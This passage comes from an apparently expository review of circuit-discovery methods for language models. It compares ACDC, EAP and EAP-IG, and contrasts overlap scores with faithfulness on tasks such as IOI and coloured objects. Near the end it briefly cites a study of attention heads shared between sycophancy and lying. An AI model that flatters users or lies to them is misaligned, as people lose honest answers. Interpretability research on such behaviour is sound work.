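where z is the node's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and F is the score of interest. This approximates the change in F from replacing z with z′, without actually running the replacement. The circuit consists of the k nodes with the highest importance, for whatever k the researcher picks.

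### Scoring a search by overlap

To compare the methods, Conmy and colleagues treated each search as a task of sorting the model's edges into those that belong to the reference circuit and those that don't. The true-positive rate is the share of reference edges that the method found, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it included. Loosening the threshold enlarges the circuit and tends to raise both rates. Plotting one rate against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

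The usual summary is the area under this curve, or AUC. If a method ranks every reference edge above all other edges, the curve goes straight up and then across the top, and the AUC is 1. Ranking the edges at random gives an AUC of about 0.5.

The AUC can fall below 0.5 even if a method makes no mistakes, because Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between points on the curve as if all the wrong edges in a gap came before the right ones. Suppose a method finds 3 of 15 reference edges without error, but can't tell the other 12 from edges that do nothing. Its curve rises to 0.2 and stays flat until the far right, so the AUC is 0.2.

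These are the AUCs for the two compiled programs.

| Program | Replacement value | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Head Importance Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | Corrupted prompt | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| X-Proportion | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | Corrupted prompt | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reverse | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when ablated activations were replaced with zeros, but it seemed to fail badly on Reverse when they were replaced with values from corrupted prompts. Its area under the curve in that case was 0.200. The reference circuit for Reverse has 15 edges, so ACDC would get this score if it found three of them and no incorrect edges, although other curves could have the same area.

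On language models, by contrast, ACDC had a higher AUC with corrupted prompts than with zeros. The scores were 0.869 and 0.539 for IOI, 0.853 and 0.701 for Greater-Than, and 0.982 and 0.906 for Docstring. Researchers had originally found those three circuits with mean or resample ablation. This is consistent with a search doing best when its ablation resembles the one used to find the reference circuit, but zero ablation may also just work less well on trained models.

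The Docstring results also show that a circuit can closely match the reference without reproducing the full model's behaviour. The reference circuit, which Conmy and colleagues reconstructed with 37 edges, has an average logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it tends to favour a wrong argument name. An ACDC circuit with 34 edges closely matched this reference and did about as badly, at −1.7. Another ACDC circuit, with 98 edges, came closer to the full model, at 0.32. At least 61 of its edges aren't in the reference, so its edge IoU can't exceed 0.38.

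### The edge that carries only positions

Miller and colleagues traced the apparent failure on X-Proportion to the edge from the input to the second layer's head. In the program, the head averages marks it gets from the MLP block, and it uses positions from the input to select which marks to average. The input edge also carries the tokens, which the head does not use.

In one example, the clean sequence is y, x, z, x, w and the corrupted sequence is z, w, w, y, x. Resample ablation gives the head its positions from the corrupted sequence, but these are the same as in the clean sequence. At the third position, the head still selects positions 1 to 3, finds the marks 0, 1 and 0, and outputs 1/3. Its output is unchanged at the other positions too, so the edge can be left out of the circuit.

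The edge is essential according to zero ablation, which removes the positions altogether. Without them, the head can't distinguish earlier tokens from later ones, so it attends evenly to the whole sequence and outputs the same fraction everywhere.

If each pair of nodes has at most one edge, the zero-ablation circuit has four edges:

- input → MLP block
- MLP block → head
- input → head
- head → output

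The resample circuit has the same edges except for input → head. The two circuits have an IoU of 0.75, although each is exactly correct by its own test.

Reverse should be an even stronger case. Where an item ends up depends on its position and the length of the list, not on the item. If all the lists are equally long, the model computes the same destinations on every prompt, so resample ablation leaves that computation intact.

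### The same searches against another reference

Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuits as their references, even when they searched with corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues instead built references from the edges that matter under resample ablation. All three methods recovered both circuits perfectly when measured against these new references.

Besides changing the reference, Miller and colleagues rewrote Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring to rank edges directly. Both methods originally ranked nodes, and Conmy and colleagues turned each set of nodes into a circuit by including every edge between them. In X-Proportion, this adds a direct edge from the MLP block to the output that the program never uses. The original results already pointed to this problem, since with zeros, Subnetwork Probing had a perfect AUC for nodes on both programs but only 0.829 and 0.801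 for edges. Part of the improvement in these two methods therefore probably comes from ranking edges directly. ACDC worked on edges from the start, so it gives a cleaner comparison.

Conmy and colleagues noticed that ACDC missed the parts that depend only on position. Their appendix describes a remedy, which was to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs so that it no longer matched the clean ones. They report that ACDC, run at the level of single neurons, then recovered exactly the parts the programs need. They don't make clear whether the edge-level runs in the table used the same remedy. If those runs did, the edge from the input to the head should have mattered in them, and the low scores would need another explanation.

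X-Proportion shows that an overlap score depends on the ablation used to define the reference circuit. A search that correctly leaves out the position edge under resample ablation scores lower against a zero-ablation reference. A search that uses zero ablation would include that edge, which would count as a false positive against the resample-ablation reference. In both cases, the lower score does not indicate an error in the search.

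### Whether the program settles the question

Miller and colleagues also use this example to support their claim that a task can't be separated from the ablation used to test it. An obvious objection is that we can know how X-Proportion works without running an ablation. The program selects tokens by position, and so do the compiled weights, whichever test a researcher runs.

Two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) illustrates this with two compiled programs that detect the letter a followed by b. One uses a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is a and whether the current letter is b. Their outputs are identical at every position tested, so telling them apart requires knowing the programs or looking inside the models. This pair is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's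 mechanism is whatever an ablation reveals.

But a circuit is a selection of parts from the mechanism, and the program doesn't determine which parts a researcher wants to include. Miller and colleagues worked out from the program that the edge carries only positions. They agree with Conmy and colleagues on how the model works and that the unused head and MLP block don't belong in the circuit. The two groups differ only over whether to count information that is the same on every prompt.

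Other attempts to derive a reference circuit directly from the model involve the same kind of decision. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) counts a part of a head as belonging to the circuit if its output is non-zero. This definition doesn't mention ablation, but it favours zero ablation because a part with a constant non-zero output qualifies. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports recovering every neuron in three compiled models, after leaving out the marker that Tracr places at the start of each sequence. This excludes parts that are active only at that marker.

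The ablation partly defines the task, in the sense that it determines what the circuit must compute itself and what it is given. The choice of ablation isn't arbitrary, because researchers can decide beforehand whether tracking positions is part of the task. However, naming the ablation doesn't fully specify the test. Resample ablation normally preserves positional information, but it destroys that information when positions are randomised, and the disputed edge becomes necessary again.

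The program is also a reliable reference only for the exact weights that the compiler produced. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting model into fewer dimensions. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its internal activations no longer matched the original's, apparently because it stored each token's target position as a single number instead of giving every possible position its own dimension.

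They advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement, because these models are far simpler than trained ones and keep each variable separate. The perfect scores that Miller and colleagues obtained show that all three methods can find a handful of edges in a tiny model when the reference fits the search. They don't show which method would do best on GPT-2, where there is no program to check the answer against.

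## Circuits that contain the right parts and still fail

Developers of circuit search methods for GPT-2 have mostly checked them against circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues scored circuits for the same task by both overlap and ablation, and found that some circuits with nearly all the right parts couldn't do the task at all. The clearest failures came from a fast search method, edge attribution patching (EAP), and stem from how it estimates an edge's importance.

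### Estimating every edge at once

Activation patching measures an edge by resample-ablating that edge alone and recording how much the score changes. This is slow because testing every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs for each prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces those runs with an estimate that needs two forward runs and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients in ordinary training).

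The estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor series. Let L be a loss that falls as the model does better, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. An edge from node u to node v carries the signal z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. Node v adds up its incoming signals, so corrupting this edge changes v's input by z′ − z. If the loss were a straight line around the clean input, it would change by the size of that step times the slope:

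**change in loss ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇L**

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, a list of slopes, one for each dimension. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The right-hand side is the edge's EAP score. One run on each prompt gives every z and z′, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so a model with more edges doesn't need more passes. Syed and colleagues ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores and kept the top ones.

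EAP's approximation is rough. On the Docstring task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between EAP's estimates and the true effects from activation patching. For the outliers they examined, the loss curve bends, so the slope at the clean input exaggerates the effect. EAP still scored well on overlap with hand-found circuits, with a higher AUC than ACDC on two of three tasks. That result was the evidence for the paper's title, "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery."

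### Why a flat gradient hides an important edge

The gradient at the clean input describes the loss only near that input. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. As the number rises from 0 to 7, the loss falls by 0.5 per unit. From 7 to 10, the loss stays the same because the next node already has a strong enough signal. Corrupting the edge raises the loss by 3.5, so the edge matters. But the slope at 10 is zero, so the EAP score is (0 − 10) × 0 = 0, the same as for an edge that does nothing.

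Hanna and colleagues fix this by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, after an older technique for working out which parts of an input a network relies on. With five steps, the score is

**(z′ − z) · ⅕ Σ ∇L at x′ + (j/5)(x − x′), for j = 1 to 5**

where x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors that represent their tokens when they enter the model. The model therefore runs on blends that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. If the signal in the example changes in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The slopes there are −0.5 three times and 0 twice, with an average of −0.3. The score is (0 − 10) × (−0.3) = 3, not far from the true 3.5.

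The same change makes KL divergence usable as a loss, because the gradients at the blended inputs aren't zero. At the clean input, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task scores such as the logit difference, which EAP-IG can also use.

Five steps is few for this kind of averaging, which usually takes 20 to 300. Hanna and colleagues tried 2 to 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits for Greater-Than, while three did about as well as fifty. They also tested a cruder method that averages two gradients, taken at the clean and corrupted inputs, and EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit seems to come from taking gradients somewhere other than the clean input, and little from approximating the whole path well.

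The straight path between the two inputs can still pass through regions where the gradient is close to zero. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that one edge's gradient on the IOI task stayed close to zero over the first and last fifth of that path. Their method instead uses gradients to choose each next point, so the path depends on the model, but the method takes nearly five times as long as EAP-IG.

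### Turning scores into a circuit

Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can produce a circuit in which a head has an edge to the output but no edges into it. Such a head passes on only corrupted signals, like MLP 0 in the invented circuit B.

Hanna and colleagues reduce the problem with a greedy search:

1. Start with the output node alone.
2. List every edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
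3. Add the edge with the largest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.

Every node in the resulting circuit has a route to the output, but some nodes may have no route from the input, so Hanna and colleagues still prune the circuit afterwards. If the search ran forwards from the input, some nodes might have no route to the output instead. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best fully connected circuit is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient exact method is likely to exist.

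Pruning can make a circuit far smaller than its nominal size. On subject–verb agreement, it removed every edge from the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges. At 1,000 edges, 807 remained after pruning for EAP, compared with 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges for each task, or up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was faithful. They also built circuits from the true activation-patching effects, to see how EAP and EAP-IG would perform if their estimates had no error. The comparison below covers EAP and EAP-IG with the ordinary task score as the loss. Scores are normalised so that 1 matches the full model.

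| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (IOI) | Both level off near 0.6 | Soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | Both pass 0.8 | Ahead up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear lead |
| Capital–Country | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 at every size | No clear lead |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG doesn't | Avoids EAP's failure |
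| Hypernymy | EAP-IG ahead by a wide and growing margin | Never fully faithful |

EAP-IG has no clear advantage on two of the six tasks, IOI and gender bias. On IOI it also falls far short of activation patching when the loss is the logit difference, but the gap disappears with KL divergence. Both comparisons use the same model, prompts and candidate edges, so the shortfall can't mean that no faithful circuit of that size exists.

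Zhang and colleagues also narrowed the gap, without changing the loss. In IOI circuits with 2.5% of the model's edges (about 800), EAP reached 56.9%, EAP-IG 62.4% and their own method 80.1%. Flat stretches along the straight path EAP-IG uses could explain part of its trouble with this task.

Activation patching doesn't always find the most faithful circuit either. It tests each edge while all the others work normally, so it can underestimate the importance of an edge that has a backup. On the hypernymy task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, and neither version of activation patching did.

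EAP-IG seems to outperform EAP mainly because it ranks the most important edges better. Its scores also correlate better with the true effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but its average error is hardly smaller than EAP's. When Hanna and colleagues compared the order of all the edges, EAP's ranking was closer to that of activation patching. EAP-IG agreed with activation patching more often only among roughly the top 50 edges. Most of the 32,491 edges barely affect the task, so a method can rank them well and still build a bad circuit by misplacing a few at the top.

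### Nearly all the heads and no behaviour

Overlap and faithfulness disagree most sharply on the circuits that people had used as evidence for EAP. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit. It was 0% faithful, and the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful.

The 90% is recall, the share of the reference that the circuit includes. Surplus nodes and the connections between nodes don't affect it, and neither does the absence of a part that the reference also lacks. The hand-found IOI circuit has no MLP blocks, so Hanna and colleagues ignore them when they compare circuits with it. An EAP circuit could therefore match all 26 heads and have perfect recall without including MLP 0, the first MLP block. In the faithfulness test, however, any MLP block outside the circuit gets only corrupted input.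 The hand-found Greater-Than circuit does include MLP blocks, which may be one reason why a similar recall came with better faithfulness on that task.

A circuit can score exactly 0% if nothing in it connects to the input. Zhang and colleagues report that, on IOI and subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits with roughly 30 to 325 edges have a faithfulness of 0, partly because pruning removes everything in them. If the same thing happened to the 90% circuit, Hanna and colleagues must have counted its nodes before pruning, since an empty circuit has no nodes. The failure would then be the same kind as circuit B's, and pruning before measuring overlap would expose it.

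The result for subject–verb agreement is harder to dismiss because the reference, the activation-patching circuit, comes from the same graph and includes MLP blocks. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit began to share more nodes and edges with this reference than the EAP-IG circuit did. Yet at that size the EAP circuit had poor faithfulness, while the EAP-IG circuit and the reference both had good faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues think the EAP circuit was probably missing one crucial edge, from the input to MLP 0.

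The paper doesn't say whether the circuits were pruned before this overlap was counted, but the sizes tested, 200 to 300 edges, hint that they were. Pruning leaves nothing of the EAP circuit at 200 edges, so its overlap there would be zero, and a line drawn from zero to a high value at 300 could well cross EAP-IG's line near 250. If the circuits were pruned first, EAP's surviving edges were connected to the input and matched the reference better than EAP-IG's, and the circuit still failed.

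Later work on a different task helps explain why one edge can matter so much. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should prefer a word like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", one like "storm". The edge from the input to MLP 0 was again among the highest scored, but MLP 0 itself contributed little directly to the choice. Punzo and colleagues infer that it prepares information about the verb for later components, which do more to determine the answer. Without that edge, a circuit may contain all the right later components but fail to give them useful input.

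Overlap and faithfulness also gave different results on IOI in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Their method was about 18 percentage points more faithful than EAP-IG, but all three methods had similar precision and recall curves against the hand-found circuit. On Greater-Than, both measures ranked the methods in the same order, with theirs first, although EAP was already 96.3% faithful, which left little room for improvement.

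### What overlap might measure instead

Overlap is easier to defend as a measure of completeness than as a predictor of faithfulness. A faithful circuit can leave out parts of the mechanism, and comparing it with a complete reference would expose the omission. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with hand-found circuits could measure completeness if those circuits were themselves complete.

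The argument is strongest for parts that work against the right answer, like the Negative Name Mover Heads on IOI. Suppose six heads each add 1 to the logit difference and a seventh subtracts 2. The model's score is 4, and the corrupted score is 0. Here are three possible circuits, assuming the contributions add up.

| Circuit | Score | Faithfulness | Node IoU with all seven heads |
|---|---|---|---|
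| All seven heads | 4 | 100% | 1.00 |
| The six helpful heads | 6 | 150% | 0.86 |
| Four of the helpful heads | 4 | 100% | 0.57 |

The four-head circuit omits two helpful heads and the only harmful one, but it is still perfectly faithful because the effects of these omissions cancel out. The overlap score correctly ranks it last.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) interpret a faithfulness score above 1 as a sign that the circuit is missing edges that hurt task performance. Checking for scores above 1 would flag the six-head circuit but not the four-head one.

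In both papers, Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score to avoid discarding parts that hurt performance. Selecting by signed score would produce circuits that perform better but explain less. Even so, they warn in the 2024 paper that their fully faithful hypernymy circuit may have reached full faithfulness by omitting important heads that hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite effect on IOI, where enlarging a circuit from 2.5% to 2.8% of the edges lowered its score. They suggest that selecting by absolute score may add edges that harm performance, including edges that carry only noise. If such an edge is part of the mechanism, the more complete circuit has the lower score.

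All of this depends on having a complete reference circuit. The IOI circuit is not convincingly complete, because its choice of backup heads is arbitrary and it has failures on the completeness test. A new circuit that correctly adds a part Wang and colleagues missed would get a lower overlap score for including it.

If either of two edges can do the job alone, a reference circuit built by activation patching may leave out both. Syed and colleagues had already warned that circuits found by hand are imperfect and add noise to the comparison, and that no reference exists for tasks nobody has yet understood. Completeness ought to be measurable without a reference, as faithfulness is. Wang and colleagues proposed a test that measures it this way, but the test takes a lot of computation, and it isn't obvious which parts to remove.

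One Bau Lab researcher is less sceptical of references, writing in the lab's course page *Automatic Circuit Discovery* that the idea of evaluating search methods against ground-truth circuits "has held up reasonably well". Some evidence supports this for choosing between methods. On Greater-Than, where the reference includes MLP blocks, EAP-IG had higher precision and recall than EAP and was also more faithful. But this result compares methods across many circuit sizes, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular circuit.

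Weighting each edge by its importance might bring overlap closer to faithfulness, since missing the edge into MLP 0 would then lower the overlap score far more than missing a minor one. Hanna and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and asked researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits. When they tried weighted comparisons in pilot experiments for the 2025 paper, all the circuits looked very similar. They attribute this to the edge scores, because EAP and EAP-IG rank edges better than they estimate the size of each edge's effect.

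### The 85% threshold

A researcher still has to decide where to cut off the list of edges. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, and for some later comparisons they used the smallest circuit that reached 85%. The 2025 paper keeps this threshold but goes back to taking the top-scoring edges instead of searching greedily. Its reason for not requiring 100% is that faithfulness rises quickly as the first edges are added but approaches 1 only after many edges of little importance are included.

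That explains why a threshold below 100% is sensible, but not why it should be 85%. That值 has become a convention, and Punzo and colleagues still used it in 2026 to select their animacy circuits. The same threshold can produce circuits of very different sizes. Qwen 3 4B reached it with 1.74% of its edges, while the other three models needed between 7% and 13%.

The percentage doesn't mean quite the same thing in each study. Hanna and colleagues ablate signals in a clean run, while Punzo and colleagues describe restoring them in a corrupted run. They also calculate a ratio for each pair of prompts and then average the ratios.

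A threshold of this kind fills a circuit with edges that count fully towards overlap but hardly affect the behaviour. For example, Punzo and colleagues' animacy circuit in GPT-2 small has 1,342 connections, counting parallel edges between the same two components as one. When they ablated only the 20 highest-ranked connections and left the rest of the model intact, faithfulness fell to 0.014. None of the other sets of 20 that they tried from the top 200 brought it below 0.71.

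Replacing those 20 connections with 20 unimportant ones would give a second circuit, also of 1,342 connections. The two circuits would share 1,322 of the 1,362 connections found in either, an IoU of 0.97. The second would almost certainly fail, since even the full model can't do the task without the 20 connections that were replaced.

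## Indirect objects and coloured objects: the case for overlap

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best support for inferring a shared mechanism from the overlap between two tasks' circuits. It compares IOI with a task about coloured objects. Merullo and colleagues wanted to answer a common criticism of circuit research, that each circuit explains only one narrow task. If a model used a different mechanism for every task, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

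### Two tasks and two circuits

A coloured-objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask what colour the pencil is. A solved example with other objects comes first and shows that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On IOI, it preferred the right name on all 1,000 prompts.

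The researchers chose the second task because they knew it from earlier work and had noticed that it seems to need the same strategy as IOI, which is to select one item from a list and copy it. A high overlap would therefore confirm a guess about two similar tasks, but wouldn't show how much overlap to expect between tasks in general.

They found both circuits by path patching, working backwards from the output as Wang and colleagues had done. For coloured objects, the paired prompt had the same list but asked about a different object. They patched only the signals between attention heads and let the MLP blocks run normally.

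| Step | Indirect objects | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads find the repeated name | Mostly the same heads find the repeated object |
| Guide the copying | Three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name | Three content gatherer heads tell the mover heads which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy the remaining name | Mostly the same heads copy a colour |
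| Lower a wrong answer | One negative mover head lowers the repeated name | The same head is nearly inactive |

The content gatherer heads are the main addition. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention from the last token to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Blocking the same attention in three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

### What the 78% counts

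The two circuits share 25 heads. Four more heads (the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head) belong only to the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers belong only to the coloured-objects circuit. The reported overlap of 78% is therefore the intersection over union, 25/32. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would share about two on average.

Merullo and colleagues got these counts by keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, the smallest cut-off that included every head they had identified in either circuit. They acknowledge that the field has no well-defined rule for which heads belong in a circuit, and a different cut-off would probably have given a different percentage.

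They also traced circuits for Greater-Than and for naming a country's capital, to see whether the circuits for any two tasks would overlap this much. They reported those overlaps as a share of the new circuit, which is a different measure from the 78%. The table uses the same measure for all three comparisons with IOI. The last column, calculated from their lists of nodes, leaves out MLP blocks.

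| Circuit | Heads shared with IOI | Share of all its nodes | Share of its heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 25 | 89% | 89% |
| Capitals | 4 | 25% | 57% |
| Greater-Than | 3 | 17% | 33% |

When only heads are counted, the coloured objects circuit still overlaps with the IOI circuit much more than the other two circuits do, but the gap is smaller, because nine of the nodes in each of those two are MLP blocks, which couldn't match anything in the heads-only IOI circuit. The four heads that the capitals circuit shares with IOI are all mover heads. Merullo and colleagues had expected this, since the model has to copy the capital's name out of its representation of the country. Some of the overlap between IOI and coloured objects probably also reflects copying, which many tasks need.

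The overlap shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on coloured objects, and one acted as a negative mover head. Node IoU can therefore be zero even when some heads behave similarly on both tasks, perhaps because a bigger model has more heads that can do the same job. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes the cautious view of this work that circuits can be reused, but that neither reuse nor its absence should be presumed in a new setting.

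### Repairing the coloured-objects circuit

On coloured objects, the inhibition heads attend to all three colours in the list and to the answer of the solved example, so they don't favour the right colour over the wrong ones. Replacing their signals with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the mover heads work as they do on IOI, a better signal from the inhibition heads should correct many of the model's mistakes.

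They tested this by overriding attention at the last token so that the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head attended only to the two wrong colours, half on each. For example, if the question was about the blue pencil, these heads attended to "black" and "yellow".

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
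| All four | 93.7% |

The changes introduced no new mistakes. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, though, because the researchers had to know the right answer to identify the wrong colours. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers would improve accuracy even if nothing else in the model resembled the IOI circuit.

The response of the mover heads is better evidence. Merullo and colleagues predicted from the IOI circuit that the mover heads would now attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. On the 496 prompts the model had already answered correctly, attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The mover heads' contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the heads they hadn't adjusted, those with the largest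 direct effect on the output before the change tended to gain the most (rank correlation 0.69).

This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, because the prediction could easily have failed. Two circuits can contain the same mover heads even if different signals control those heads in each task. In that case, the overlap would still be 78%, but changing the inhibition heads wouldn't have redirected the mover heads. The researchers had found a specific relation between these two groups of heads in the indirect-object task, and the repair tested whether it also held in the coloured-objects task.

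But the four adjusted heads are the ones that the IOI circuit has and the coloured-objects circuit lacks. The experiment therefore shows only that the model can use the inhibition step on coloured objects. Normally it relies on the content gatherers, which direct the mover heads towards an answer instead of away from one. The claim of a shared mechanism therefore holds best for finding the repeated word and for the final copying. A useful control would make other heads in the same layers attend to the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues ran a control of this kind for the content gatherers but don't report one for the repair.

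They can only speculate about why the model doesn't use its inhibition heads properly. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object the question is about may not be ready in time.

The same group extended the idea to a third task in *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024). The prompt lists several objects, then lists all but one of them again, and GPT-2 small has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues broke each inhibition head's output into 64 directions and found that one or two of them carried most of the signal to a mover head. By setting three of these directions by hand, they could choose which position in the list the mover head attended to. This raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's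 accuracy with four. They again used the position of the right answer to choose the setting, but the result shows more precisely what the tasks have in common. They share a signal for a position in a list, carried by a small part of each head's output, which a count of shared heads can't show.

### What overlap has in its favour

Once researchers have circuits for ten tasks, they can measure the overlap between all 45 pairs without running the model again. Testing every circuit on every other task would take 90 evaluations, each of which requires a choice of ablation and of score. The overlap still depends on the ablation used to find the circuits, though.

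Overlap also has a chance baseline, whereas there is no obvious baseline for how well an unrelated circuit should perform. However, overlap can easily exceed that of random sets of heads, because useful heads tend to cluster in certain layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of heads shared between sycophancy and lying, therefore adds a stricter baseline that accounts for layers.

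*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits for six unrelated tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. Many of the shared nodes seem to be needed for almost anything the model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 nodes belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks.

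Li and Subramani direct this criticism at Merullo and colleagues, among others, because a shared node may reflect a shared algorithm or may just be necessary for every task. The criticism only partly applies to the 78% overlap, because Merullo and colleagues counted no MLP blocks and found much less overlap with Greater-Than. It could still apply to their mover heads, because the capitals task also uses some of them.

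Using smaller units can make circuits more specific to a task but less stable across its prompts. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were stable within a task but hardly specific to it. When Li and Subramani used single neurons as nodes, ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only 3.9% of the circuit for any one prompt.

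Overlap can be informative even when it is low. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares how 13 models handle sums written in digits and in words. The circuits for digits and for English had an average IoU of only 0.145, but models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker for Spanish (0.58) and not significant for Italian (0.47). A common cause, such as better training, could produce both the overlap and the accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that the shared units cause the higher accuracy.

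The main advantage of overlap is that it shows which parts two circuits share. Merullo and colleagues could design the repair because they had compared the two circuits head by head. A single score for how well one circuit runs on another task doesn't show which heads to adjust.

They traced each circuit only once, though, so the 78% overlap has no error estimate. To estimate the error, researchers would need to extract each circuit several times, using fresh prompts each time, and measure how much the circuits for the same task overlap.

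### The same head in two tasks

Overlap counts a head as shared if it matters in both tasks, even if it does something different in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) looked for changes in what a head does when the instruction changes but most of the prompt stays the same. Their prompts state which of three connections exist: A to B, B to C, and A to C. They asked the model either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether A connects directly to C.

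They shifted the output of an early head slightly and measured the response of later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction more than doubled the early head's influence on one later head and changed its influence on another from negative to slightly positive. In the larger models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also switched the task by editing the model's internal state without changing the prompt, and the same heads began to respond to different facts.

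How much this matters seems to depend on the model. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response from a change in an earlier one, using the relation between the two heads measured either in the current task state or as an average over both states. Using the current state reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

Whether such a head does different work depends partly on how we describe it. A mover head copies a name in one task and a colour in the other, and Merullo and colleagues reasonably call both copying. Likewise, a head that responds to one fact or another, depending on the instruction, could be described as reading whichever fact the task needs. Counting shared heads can't settle which description is right, but we can compare what the heads write. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that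 two ways of prompting for the same task share 73% of the heads that represent the task, and that these heads also produce the same outputs. Heads reused by different tasks often produced different outputs for each task.

### String edits: testing function as well

*Circuit Compositions*, a later study of reuse, tested both overlap and function. Mondorf, Wold and Plank trained a small transformer of about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They found a circuit for each operation by learning which neuron activations to keep and mean-ablating the rest, then ran each circuit on its own operation and on others. Every circuit scored at least 0.90 for faithfulness on its own operation, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's.

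Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, and about 60% of the smaller circuit in each pair was also in the larger one. Mondorf and colleagues had expected this, because all three operations rearrange the string. But these circuits did worse on other operations than the circuits that overlapped less, so a researcher who ranked pairs by IoU would have overestimated how well these circuits transfer.

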